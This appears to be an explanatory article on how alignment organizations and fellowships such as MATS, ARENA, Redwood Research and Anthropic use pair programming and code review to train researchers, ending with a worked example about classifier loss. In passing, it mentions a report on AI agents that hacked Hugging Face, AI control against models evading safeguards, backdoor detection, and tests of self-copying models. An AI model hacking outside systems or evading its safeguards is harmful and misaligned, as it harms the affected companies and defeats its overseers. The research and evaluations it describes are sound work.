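# Pairing and code review as research training in alignment organizations and fellowships

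## What pairing and code review are, and who uses them to train alignment researchers

Pairing means writing code with a colleague, and code review means having a colleague read and comment on code after it is written. Software companies use both to catch mistakes and spread knowledge among their staff. Organizations that work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also use them to train new researchers as they write experiments.

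In pairing, or pair programming, two people work on the same code at the same time, in one room or over a shared screen. One person, the driver, types while the other, the navigator, watches, asks questions and thinks a few steps ahead. In the University of Edinburgh's *Pair programming for collaborative learning in online computer labs*, a mathematics lecturer describes having students swap roles every 15 to 20 minutes, so that both drove at least once in an hour-long class.

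Suppose two people want to know whether a language model changes its answers to please the user. They ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with the sentence "I think the answer is B" added. While the driver writes the loop that sends the prompts, the navigator asks how often B is the right answer. If it often is, a model that switches to B may only be answering more accurately, so before paying for any runs, the pair rewrites the added sentence to name a wrong option every time.

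In code review, one person reads and comments on another's code, before or after anyone relies on its results. Teams usually do this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Reviewers see which lines the author added and deleted, write comments beside them, and approve the changes or ask for corrections. In the same experiment, one of the two might open a pull request containing a scoring function that takes the first capital letter from A to D in the model's reply as its answer. A reviewer might then notice that a reply beginning "Actually, it is C" would count as an A, and ask the author to fix the function and rerun the experiment before the figure goes into a paper.

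### Why a newcomer's habits show in the code

Technical alignment research divides roughly into theoretical work, which is close to mathematics, and empirical work, which means running experiments on transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, as do most teams on fellowships (supervised research programmes for newcomers, usually lasting weeks or months). The figure is one person's guess, but job advertisements are consistent with it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for alignment research engineers who could call themselves both scientists and engineers.

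An empirical project repeats a short loop in which the researcher writes prompts or assembles a dataset, runs or trains a model on it, scores the outputs, plots the scores, and uses the plot to decide what to try next. Everything before that decision is code, and the code contains many scientific choices, such as which replies count as refusals, how many samples each prompt gets, and what happens to a reply that hits the length limit. A bad choice seldom makes the program crash, and the result is a wrong number that looks plausible. A pairing partner or reviewer can notice careless code, which leads to wrong findings, or a vague research question, which leads to code that measures the wrong thing.

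Newcomers tend to be weak in either research or engineering. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* separates general research skill (reading papers, designing experiments, noticing contradictions in the results) from engineering skill (writing code that works, running experiments, setting up their infrastructure). It describes two typical entrants: scientists from physics, mathematics or cognitive science who have written little code, and software engineers who have never done research. A mentor working with a physicist therefore looks for different gaps than one working with a former backend engineer, and the two entrants can teach each other. Selection reflects the same division. Applicants to the empirical track at MATS, the largest of the fellowships below by number of mentors, take one or two standard tests of technical implementation and of research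 taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the time.

### The organizations and programmes

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In October 2021, when it had ten staff, it described its work as applied alignment research, which takes ideas for aligning AI systems and tries to make them work in practice. It is now closely associated with AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even when the AI model is trying to get around them. Redwood also does investigations. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists an August 2026 joint report with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Redwood refers people who want a fellowship there to MATS and Astra, where its staff are mentors.

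MATS is an independent nonprofit that matches fellows with mentors, the senior researchers responsible for their projects. By its own count, it has 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It divides its work into seven broad research areas, called tracks, and each track into streams, which are groups of fellows working on a shared agenda under one mentor or mentor team. Research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors to help with progress and obstacles, but they don't lead the science. Fellows usually hand in a research plan midway through the program and present their work at a closing symposium.

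Each MATS stream sets its own way of working, so general claims about how MATS trains researchers are rarely safe. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced five weeks of online exploration for about 32 people, only some of whom would continue to the full programme. In the Anthropic stream, as MATS describes it, fellows hear project pitches from Anthropic researchers and have about a week to try projects before stating a preference. From the second week, they work under whoever pitched their project. They meet their mentors weekly, and on some projects the fellows also hold a short daily meeting among themselves. In MATS's *Redwood Research*, the mentors ask for "fast empirical iterators and strategists" to work on control. A biosecurity mentor tells applicants "I will not debug code" and offers two half-hour meetings a week for strategic direction.

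The Anthropic Fellows Program started as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and, according to Anthropic, has taken in more than 200 fellows. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with their mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists five mentors from Redwood, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic who take part through fellowships their companies run jointly with Constellation. Aryan Bhatt, once an Astra fellow under Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, now leads a team at Redwood and mentors fellows in both Astra and MATS, so he can pass on habits he learned from Shlegeris. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the organizers require strong Python and promise a weekly meeting with a senior researcher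 and another with a research manager.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course that many people take before a fellowship. It teaches machine-learning engineering through structured exercises, and participants spend most of the early days pair programming. LASR Labs is a research programme that puts participants in teams of three or four under one supervisor, and each team has to submit a paper. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment team, runs the smaller AIAF Fellowship with the AI Alignment Foundation.

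The organizers announce these lengths and formats for their current or next runs:

| Programme | Dates and length | Place and format |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 28 September to 4 December 2026, 10 weeks | Berkeley and London; one project per fellow under a mentor, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 19 January to 10 April 2027, 12 weeks | Mainly Berkeley and London; remote in exceptional cases |
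| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months, next cohort from January 2027 | One project with an Anthropic mentor |
| Astra, Constellation | September 2026 to February 2027 | In person in Berkeley, with a second base in London |
| ARENA 9.0 | 5 October to 6 November 2026, 4 to 5 weeks | In person in London; about 30 participants; a one-week project at the end |
| LASR Labs | 11 January to 9 April 2027, 13 weeks | In person in London; a week of choosing projects, then 12 weeks on the paper |
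| AIAF Fellowship, AE Studio | From 8 September 2026, 8 weeks | Remote; six places; a research manager works with each team every day |

The safety teams at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hire newcomers and also mentor them through outside programs. Anthropic has long promoted pairing to applicants. An older, undated advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, for the team that studies what happens inside neural networks, asks for people who "enjoy pair programming (we love to pair!)". Google DeepMind researchers supervise at LASR Labs and mentor at MATS, and Callum McDougall, who works there, founded ARENA. OpenAI researchers mentor through MATS and Astra, and the company announced its own safety fellowship in April 2026. Smaller research organizations make more specific promises. FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit, offers scientists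 "engineering mentorship via code review, pair programming and regular 1-to-1s" in a reposted advertisement, *Research Scientist*.

Most of the people a mentor pairs with are new to alignment, but few are new to both research and programming. By ARENA's count, twelve of the 26 participants in its eighth run, in May and June 2026, held or were pursuing doctorates. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median entrant to the full-time paid fellowships has one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent.

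### Who works beside whom

Training by pairing and review involves three kinds of relationship. The most common in courses is between peers. For example, two ARENA participants who met that week work through the same exercise, and neither knows the answer. Each gets immediate help from the other and has to explain their thinking aloud. The lecturer in the University of Edinburgh account found that pairs fixed many simple errors, such as faulty syntax, on their own, which left tutors free to help students with harder problems. But peers cannot teach each other what neither of them knows. The pairs that failed in Edinburgh were mostly an experienced coder with a complete beginner, or two complete beginners.

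When a junior researcher pairs with a senior one, the junior sees decisions that papers leave out: which outputs the senior reads before trusting an average, how soon they give up on a run, which bug they suspect first. Pairing takes senior researchers' time, and programmes guarantee little of it. MATS asks fellows for forty hours of research a week and tells them to expect at least one hour with their mentor. Over a ten-week programme, that minimum comes to ten hours, enough for a handful of pairing sessions if the mentor spends it all that way, but mentors also have to discuss results and plans. Some mentors give more time. At the Alignment Research Center, a theory group that takes MATS fellows, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. A prospective fellow who wants to learn by pairing has to ask about the particular mentor, because mentoring varies within a programme.

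An author and a reviewer look at the same code at different times. This suits people in different time zones and leaves a written record that the author can consult on the next project. The author also has to write code that someone who was not there can follow. In its advertisement *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI tells applicants that they will develop research taste in project meetings and programming style through code reviews. In practice the two overlap, since the reviewer who caught "Actually" being counted as an A was correcting a measurement. Reviewers see only what the author submits, however. A pull request does not include abandoned runs or experiments that the author never thought of, while a partner at the same screen would have seen the abandoned runs and might have suggested the missing experiments. The reviewer may be a peer or a senior colleague, so this relation can overlap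 with both of the others.

### The kinds of source

Nearly all the evidence about these practices comes from people describing their own work. Mentors' written norms, such as Ethan Perez's "tips for empirical alignment research", to which LASR Labs refers applicants, show what a mentor asks for but not whether anyone complies. Job advertisements show what an employer wants applicants to expect, but they are weak evidence of daily practice because recruiters reuse text. The line about loving to pair, for example, appears word for word in a later engineering advertisement from Anthropic. Organizers' retrospectives contain numbers and working detail, such as ARENA's use of participants' daily comments on their partners in an algorithm that chooses new pairs. However, their main measure of learning is participants' ratings of their own skill, which the organizers themselves collect and publish.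 Participants' posts and testimonials come closest to describing what a session was like, but they come mostly from people who stayed and were willing to write. The lecturer in the University of Edinburgh account had a similar problem, since only 10 to 20% of students typically answer feedback surveys, and one who disliked working in pairs had stopped going to many of the classes. Even sincere testimonials can lack detail about method. Constellation's recruiting page quotes Bhatt as saying that Shlegeris "taught me a lot about doing good research", but the quotation doesn't specify whether he learned it over shared code, in weekly meetings or in conversation over lunch.

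## Pairing between peers in training courses and research sprints

Many newcomers first pair with another newcomer, on a two- to six-week course they take before joining a mentor's project. The exercises have known answers, so a pair that makes a mistake loses an afternoon, and nobody relies on the result. Several of these courses descend from a bootcamp that Redwood Research ran twice in 2022.

### MLAB and REMIX at Redwood

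Redwood organized the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, who posts as Buck, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) offered about 20 places on the three-week course, which ran from 3 to 22 January 2022 with 28 participants. They promised each participant a desktop computer with the machine-learning software already set up, but did not mention pairing.

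Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, told applicants to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, five days a week, with an optional sixth day, plus lectures and readings. Excluding the optional days, this was about 120 hours of pairing over the three weeks from 15 August to 2 September 2022. The planned cohort was about 40 people. The organizers advised against combining the course with any other commitment. Because they preferred deep understanding to full coverage, they also warned that some people would not finish every exercise.

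Participants in the first cohort rebuilt well-known systems. They wrote a program that draws three-dimensional scenes, as practice in handling large arrays of numbers, and then built ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer. In the second week they built BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, and adapted them to new tasks. The third week covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and ways of splitting training across several processors. An optional fourth week was for participants' own projects.

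These exercises suit two people who don't know the answer, because the pair can check its own work. After building ResNet or BERT, participants loaded in the weights that the original network had learned in training. The rebuilt network behaves like the original if every layer is right, but a mistake in one layer usually makes its outputs nonsensical. Shlegeris gave a similar reason for the design. He thought people learned much faster by implementing small things than by reading papers or replicating whole papers at once, because they found out sooner whether they had got something right.

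When a pair could not work out its error, it needed a teaching assistant. Redwood paid its assistants a salary and required them either to know the material already or to have a month free beforehand to study all of it. A reader asked whether someone with little machine-learning experience could use that month to qualify. Max Nadeau replied that this was possible but unlikely, and that such a person would do better as a participant.

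Redwood did not explain in either announcement how it matched partners or how often they changed. It limited the skill gap between partners by asking for strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Several people in the first cohort had still worried that their background in machine learning was too strong or too weak, but they reported in the final survey that the content had been valuable. Redwood hired three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants.

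Redwood reused the format that winter to prepare people for research. REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was a month-long programme in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the computations behind a network's behaviour. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of them for December, January or both. The first week followed MLAB, with pair programming and a prepared curriculum, and the organizers published an approximate plan for it:

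| Day | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read and alter the activity of individual parts of a network |
| Tuesday | Replicate results about induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Investigate the same induction heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for turning an explanation of a model's behaviour into tests that can refute it |
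| Thursday | Replicate Redwood's results on a small model trained to tell whether strings of parentheses balance |
| Friday | Replicate some of Redwood's results on how GPT-2 works out who receives an object in a sentence |

Pairs spent three of the five days on replications, so the staff knew what they should find. After that week, participants moved into small groups to study unexplained behaviours. They spent part of their time on their own investigations and the rest reading and criticizing other people's. Redwood looked for team leaders who would arrive early, stay for about two months and help the others get started. It also planned to require causal scrubbing on all serious work participants submitted for internal review.

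One Redwood researcher described this work as forming a hunch about part of a model, testing it, and finding it partly right and partly wrong. The researcher often imagined having to convince an adversary of each result, and said the adversary was sometimes real. A navigator can play that role while the experiment is still easy to change, so the habit of questioning a partner's code in the first week is useful later, when there is no known answer to check against.

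Redwood Research lists no plans for a third MLAB but shares the curriculum on request. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week course for people with no machine-learning experience, based on the MLAB curriculum. ARENA also drew on the curriculum for its exercises.

### How ARENA matches partners

ARENA had five full-time participants in its first run and 11 in its third. It took 33 for its fourth, in September and October 2024, and later cohorts have stayed close to 30. A small group can sort out its own partners, but organizers need a system for pairing 30 people.

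ARENA chooses pairs with an algorithm that uses a two-minute form participants fill in at the end of each day. The algorithm is designed to match people with the partners they work best with, based on their answers about that day's pairing. The form also has space for concerns and requests, so participants can privately report a problem with a partner. ARENA used this system in its seventh run, in January and February 2026, and again in the eighth. The organizers could change pairs every day, but they do not report how often they do.

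The algorithm matches people who report working well together. Two people who like each other and work at the same speed will probably rate the day highly, but so may a pair in which one person did the work and the other was happy not to. An organizer who copies the form could add a question about how long each person typed.

The algorithm also has to work with whoever enrols. ARENA reports that only four of the 26 people who finished the eighth run had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, so at least nine of the 13 pairs at any one time had no such engineer. Many of the others were academics from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They could teach each other about experiments, but a pair of scientists is less likely to notice that its code is hard to reuse. In the seventh run, seven of 29 participants had at least a year of engineering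 experience. That run also had an odd number of participants, both overall and in its optional first week, which 23 people attended, so on a full day someone had to work alone or in a group of three.

The eighth run of ARENA began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can or will do. In the evaluations week, participants write test questions with the help of language models and build AI agents to test. Some participants found that these exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. Two newcomers working together can see when their GPT-2 produces gibberish, but they may not notice that an evaluation is weak because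 it still produces a score.

Participants who need help can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack, and several named the teaching, including this function, as one of the best things about the course. But a pair has to realize it is stuck before it can call for help, so the organizers are considering bookable individual sessions and afternoon drop-in groups for the hardest days of the interpretability and reinforcement learning weeks. The individual sessions would also help participants who understand less than their partner and don't want to say so in front of them.

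More time for lectures means less time for pairing. About ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, most often as rushed, though a similar number praised them. The suggested remedies were to lengthen the lectures and shorten the pairing, to have participants read the material first and meet later to consolidate it, or to hand out a short outline the evening before. The outline seems the easiest to try because it takes no time from pairing, and it would let a slower partner arrive knowing the vocabulary.

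### TARA and part-time courses

TARA is a part-time course that runs for 14 weeks. Its organizers report a completion rate of 90% and an average score of 9.43 out of 10 for how likely participants were to recommend it. Participants in the second MLAB gave an average of 9.2 when Redwood asked how likely they were to recommend it, and 26 of the 27 people who started ARENA's eighth run finished it. These figures describe whole courses, so they don't separate the effect of pairing from that of the teaching or the company of other participants.

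A 90% completion rate is high for a course people take alongside a job or degree, but one participant in ten still left. When a course is taught in pairs, each departure leaves someone without a partner. Part-time participants also do different amounts of work between meetings, so two people who start at the same level may be a week apart by the middle of the course. Organizers can reduce both problems by changing partners often and keeping a spare teaching assistant to fill in.

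### What participants say about it

Participants most often mention the benefit of learning from people with different backgrounds. *CAMBRIA's 1st Edition* describes a three-week course for 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which centred on pair programming. The writer, who had been both staff and participant on other AI safety programmes, thought the wide variation in prior knowledge was part of the course's appeal, because partners taught each other their tricks. One participant in ARENA's seventh run had not expected to learn so much from talking to the others at meals and while pairing. A participant in the eighth run thought the curriculum would have been "much much harder to do alone".

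Some of the benefits are social. A participant in ARENA's fourth run found pairing a better way to get to know people than most social events. This helps newcomers looking for collaborators, since a day of debugging together shows how someone reacts to being wrong. In a discussion of the report on ARENA's second run, one of the organizers said connections, motivation and community were a big part of what such courses give people. After MLAB's second cohort, the organizer had quit a job and begun working on alignment full-time, despite not yet being ready to apply for full-time positions.

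Participants in the eighth run, however, disagreed about pairing more than about anything else in the programme. Many called it the most valuable format for the curriculum and said it also taught them skills outside the curriculum. The organizers explain why some participants liked pairing but not why others didn't, which is what another organizer would most like to know.

*Deco's Quick takes* describes pairing from the slower partner's side. Deco had worked as a software engineer in Swift, a language mainly for Apple devices, before attending ARBOx, a short course in Oxford, and then ARENA. At ARBOx, Deco was often the weaker partner, struggling to remember the basic syntax of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, beside people with postgraduate or professional experience in machine learning. Matching partners by years of coding can therefore still produce a lopsided pair.

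When one partner is faster, they tend to take the keyboard because that finishes the exercise sooner, and the slower partner is left watching. The Edinburgh lecturer dealt with this by having students swap roles on a timer, but Redwood and ARENA describe no such rule in their announcements and impact reports. A timer is probably most useful in the first days, when people don't yet know each other well enough to ask for the keyboard.

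Participants describe tiredness mainly as a lack of time to absorb the material. Six of the 26 people in ARENA's eighth run thought the course was too short, mostly because they wanted time to review or catch up. Some people got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises. Pairing makes it harder to pause, since someone who stops to think for 20 minutes also stops their partner. An hour of solo review at the end of the day would give people time to think without breaking up the pairs. Four participants also found the shared London office too crowded to concentrate well, which is a particular problem for people who have to talk while they work.

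### Research sprints in pairs

Someone who pairs on exercises with known answers gets little practice in choosing what to do. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a writer with ties to MATS argues that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, and come with tests that show whether an answer is right. Researchers, by contrast, have to design experiments, set up their own infrastructure and decide which results matter. The writer proposes moving the course towards research sprints, short periods in which participants pursue an open question.

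The criticism describes the exercises fairly, but a beginner who cannot yet build a transformer will spend a sprint fixing errors and make few research decisions. ARENA already ends with a week of projects, and it added a hackathon in its eighth run. Participants valued having two chances to run a small project of their own, and several wanted more time for the final one.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a sprint in pairs to choose whom he will supervise at MATS. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, set out the stages for one round:

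1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and send him a write-up.
2. About 32 of them join the online exploration phase, which is paid, runs from 29 September to 31 October and ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs.
3. The eight or so people with the best sprint projects go on to 12 weeks of paid, in-person research, from 5 January to 27 March. They write a paper, and Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

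The order makes sense because the application shows what someone can do alone, and the sprint then shows what they can do with a partner on a question with no known answer. Nanda warned applicants to expect unstructured, self-driven learning, so each pair has to decide for itself when to give up on an idea. Pairing also halves Nanda's meeting time, since four pairs take six hours a week and eight people with separate projects and meetings of the same length would take twelve.

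The stakes are higher in the sprint than in a course exercise because only about a quarter of the participants advance, and Nanda judges them on a joint project. A strong researcher may miss out because of a poor partner, or a weak one may advance on a partner's work. The earlier solo write-up helps because the mentor can compare it with the joint project. Mentors who copy this design could also ask each partner to explain a decision the other made, which takes a few minutes and will be hard for someone who only followed along.

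Using a sprint to select people may also change how they pair. Partners on a course lose nothing by stopping to explain something, but in a two-week sprint their chances of selection depend on the result, so the stronger partner has a reason to take over the hard parts. An organizer who mainly wants participants to teach each other should avoid using the sprint for selection, or at least tell them that explaining their work to a partner counts toward it.

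### A day on a course

The announcements and impact reports from Redwood, ARENA and the Oxford course outline the day without an hourly schedule. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, the page for ARBOx, gives the simplest outline, in which participants hear lectures in the morning and short talks from experts during lunch, then work in pairs for the rest of the day.

In ARENA's eighth run, the day began with a lecture, after which pairs worked through the exercises and called a teaching assistant when they needed one. Participants ate lunch and dinner with other people in the office, and many felt they learned most about the wider field at these meals. They filled in the pairing form at the end of the day. From the second week, they could also hear a guest speaker at least twice a week.

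MLAB probably had the longest day. With eight hours of pairing, and assuming an hour each for the lecture and lunch, it lasted ten hours, not including the reading.

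## Pairing with a senior researcher on live experiments

A fellowship project has no original to check results against, unlike a course exercise in which a pair rebuilds an existing network. The fellow may not have seen enough failed experiments to question a plausible result, but a more experienced researcher might, especially if they are both looking at the same screen.

John Hughes was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023 and has since worked with Ethan Perez of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, they advise groups doing early, exploratory work to explain the goal of each experiment and discuss next steps often, rather than review each other's code thoroughly. Newcomers on such a project can't count on a reviewer to catch their mistakes. Whether those mistakes are caught depends a lot on who joins the discussions and whether they look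 at the code and outputs together.

### Redwood's staff

Redwood supervises juniors as employees and, through MATS and Astra, as fellows. In an undated forum comment, Nate Thomas, then its chief executive, described a plan to collect project ideas from alignment researchers across the field, hire researchers and engineers to carry them out, and give those hires managerial and operational support. Under this plan, a junior employee could be working on a question that someone outside Redwood had chosen, and would need a senior colleague who understood why it mattered.

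In 2023, anonymous critics argued that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers and that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship. They based this on conversations with people they did not name, so outsiders can't check it. In his reply, Thomas called scaling up too quickly Redwood's most important error. He said it had strained a leadership team with little management experience and contributed to some employees having an unexpectedly bad time. He expected that with a smaller staff, each person would get better management and better opportunities to grow as a researcher. He disputed other criticisms, such as the claim that Redwood had not understood the existing literature before one of its projects, but did not respond directly to the point about REMIX.

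Thomas's admission is better evidence than the critics' charge because he had no reason to exaggerate the problem. However, he was writing about management in general, and good managers don't necessarily pair. In any case, a large intake leaves little time for each newcomer. If ten researchers each spent three hours a week mentoring, and split that time evenly among 40 newcomers, each newcomer would get 45 minutes, about enough for one short pairing session and no other meeting.

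In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt describe some of the judgement that a junior researcher working beside them might have absorbed. On a project to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour, they started with complicated methods, then found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt says they were slow to work this out. By early 2023, Shlegeris says, their rule was "We always need to do the simplest thing first."

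Shlegeris also recalls a week's holiday during the interpretability bootcamp, around December 2022. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether this kind of interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew more sceptical. The participants, who had come to learn these methods, were away at the time. Mentors probably make many of their most instructive decisions alone. A mentor who wants juniors to learn from such a decision has to retrace the reasoning with them, including the parts that turned out to be wrong.

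### Anthropic's job advertisements

Anthropic's clearest public statement about pairing is in an undated advertisement on its job board, *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)*. RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safety measures to what its models can do. The job was in safety testing, checking whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic listed "Thrive in collaborative environment (we love pair programming!)" among the signs of a good fit.

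Anthropic uses nearly the same phrase about pair programming in advertisements for very different jobs. In *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, enjoying pair programming is the last of nine preferred qualifications. A sample project is finding out within hours why a test suite has returned strange numbers in the middle of a training run, which suits two people working together. *Research Engineer, Universes*, for a team that builds training environments for AI agents, lists good research taste or senior technical experience, so the pairing there may be mostly between experienced people. The advertisement closest to training newcomers is *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, which is for people with significant software experience who want to learn more about machine-learning research.

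The Alignment Science team, whose researchers mentor MATS fellows, does not mention pairing in its advertisements. The closest line, in both the San Francisco and London versions of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, describes people who "Prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". The team may still pair every day, since the presence or absence of a stock phrase proves little about how a team works. At most, Anthropic's advertisements show that it wants some of its engineers to expect and like pairing. They don't show how often anyone pairs, whether seniors pair with juniors, or whether fellows get the same treatment as employees.

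### MATS, Astra and the fellows' programmes

A fellow's senior partner could be the mentor, another employee of the mentor's organization, an earlier participant or a research manager. Hughes, an earlier participant, wrote most of the workflow advice that he and Perez published, partly for people starting MATS. A new fellow may find it easier to ask him a basic question than to ask Perez. Bhatt, the former Astra fellow, is now a mentor himself, for Redwood. Research managers, who don't lead the science, are probably the least likely of the four to pair on an experiment.

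In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic promises direct mentorship from its researchers and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems, so a mentor can join a fellow's session without exposing anything confidential. But fellows don't see how the mentor works in the company's own codebase.

| Arrangement | Contact | Pairing with a senior | Source |
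|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood employees and their managers | Unknown | Unknown | Thomas |
| Anthropic employees and their colleagues | Unknown | Advertised for some teams; frequency unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic fellow and an Anthropic researcher | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| MATS fellow and the Anthropic researcher who pitched the project | Weekly | Unknown | MATS |
| MATS fellows with Perez, Hughes and other collaborators | Often a daily meeting among close collaborators, plus daily written updates | Unknown | Hughes and Perez |
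| Two MATS fellows under Nanda | An hour and a half a week with Nanda | Unknown; the fellows work as a pair | Nanda |
| MATS fellow and a biosecurity mentor | Two half-hour meetings a week | None on debugging, by the mentor's own rule | MATS |
| Astra fellow, a senior researcher and a research manager | Weekly with each | Unknown | Constellation |
| AIAF team and its research manager | Daily | Unknown | AE Studio |
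| FAR.AI scientist and engineering mentors | Regular one-to-one meetings | Promised; frequency unknown | FAR.AI |

The people in a row marked "unknown" may pair every day. Applicants can find out by asking the mentor how many hours the mentor spent writing code with a fellow in the past month. They can also ask a current fellow, since mentors may remember the planned hours better than the actual ones.

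### Setting up a session

The junior should do most of the typing, or they will end up just watching, as the slower partner does in a pair of newcomers. The senior should type when they want to show how they explore a new result, because the junior needs to see the order in which the senior opens files and draws plots. Ten or fifteen minutes of this at the start is probably enough, and then the junior can take over and try the same steps on a different result.

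For remote sessions, Hughes and Perez recommend Tuple, a pair programming tool that lets one person take control of the other's computer during a screen share. They praise its video quality and low delay, and say that a host can pair with guests who have no paid subscription. A mentor with one paid account can then work with several fellows. Shared control lets a pair swap roles in seconds without sending code between machines. It also makes it easier for an impatient senior to take over, so it helps to agree beforehand that the senior will ask first.

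Working in the same room allows short, unplanned sessions, and a junior can ask questions that they would not book a call for. But many seniors and juniors work in different buildings. Anthropic expects its staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time. Its Alignment Science team has its hub in San Francisco, and London recruits travel there occasionally. With an eight-hour time difference, a pair split between the two cities has perhaps two hours a day when both can reasonably be at work, and meetings also have to fit into those hours. Recording sessions can partly make up for this. Hughes and Perez pay for a Google subscription that records video calls and lets them run past an hour, and a junior could use such a recording to replay the ten minutes in which the senior moved too fast. Both people should agree to being recorded, because some juniors will ask fewer basic questions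 on a recording.

The length of a session depends mostly on how long an experiment takes to return a result. In a comment on Hughes and Perez's advice, a supervisor of interpretability projects (presumably Neel Nanda, since one of the two thanks him as Neel) said that experiments in his field often take a few minutes or even seconds. A pair can run dozens of those in an hour. If each result takes a night, a pair can only prepare the run or study its output. Another commenter often gets a signal within minutes by training a model of about one billion parameters on a single processor, which would also work for a shared session on a training project.

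Small delays add up when two people are waiting. The same commenter gives the example of a script that spends two minutes converting text into tokens, the units a language model reads, and then crashes at the first training step. A pair that reruns it 15 times while looking for the bug spends half of a one-hour session waiting. The junior can prevent this by saving the converted text beforehand, and should also save the model's replies so that the pair doesn't pay for them again with each rerun.

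The junior should also arrive with a question. Before starting an experiment, Hughes and Perez ask themselves what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, and whether they are changing too many things at once. If the junior writes three or four lines of answers the evening before, the senior has something to disagree with straight away. The next most useful thing to bring is a single file of every input and output, with a plotting script that reads it, so the pair can look at individual replies when the average seems odd.

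### A constructed session

This example is invented. A fellow wants to know whether a language model's written reasoning shows that it was given a hint. She asks the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice each, once with a hint at the answer in the prompt and once without. She then trains a small classifier to label each reply "hint" or "no hint", using the 1,600 replies to the first 800 questions for training and the 400 replies to the last 200 for testing. The classifier gets 62% of the test replies right, and its test loss is 0.81.

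She tells her mentor that the classifier has found something, since random guessing would score 50%, and that a larger one should find more. She plans to train three larger models overnight at four learning rates each, 12 runs in all. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. The plan is sensible enough, and the commenter who described the slow script lists failing to try several learning rates as a common mistake.

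The mentor asks about the loss first. For each reply, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and the test loss is the average over all 400. A classifier that knew nothing and gave each label a probability of one half would score

−ln 0.5 = 0.693.

The fellow's classifier is right more often than a coin, yet its loss is worse than that of a classifier that never commits itself. This can happen because the penalty for being confident and wrong is steep. Suppose it put 84% on its chosen label every time. Each right answer would cost −ln 0.84 = 0.17 and each wrong one −ln 0.16 = 1.83, for an average of

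0.62 × 0.17 + 0.38 × 1.83 ≈ 0.80,

which is close to what she has. If it had claimed only 62% confidence, in line with its real accuracy, the loss would have been 0.66. Overconfidence alone doesn't make the accuracy figure wrong, since pulling every probability towards one half would lower the loss without changing a single answer. But it is a reason to find out what the classifier is so sure about before spending a night on larger versions of it.

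The mentor suspects that the test set contains more replies of one kind, so a classifier could reach 62% accuracy by always predicting the more common label. The fellow counts 200 of each. The mentor drops the idea and asks her to plot the training and test loss after each pass through the training data. The training loss falls to 0.05 by the fifth pass. The test loss is lowest after the first pass, at 0.66, and then climbs to 0.81 while the accuracy barely changes, which means the extra training made the classifier more confident without improving it.

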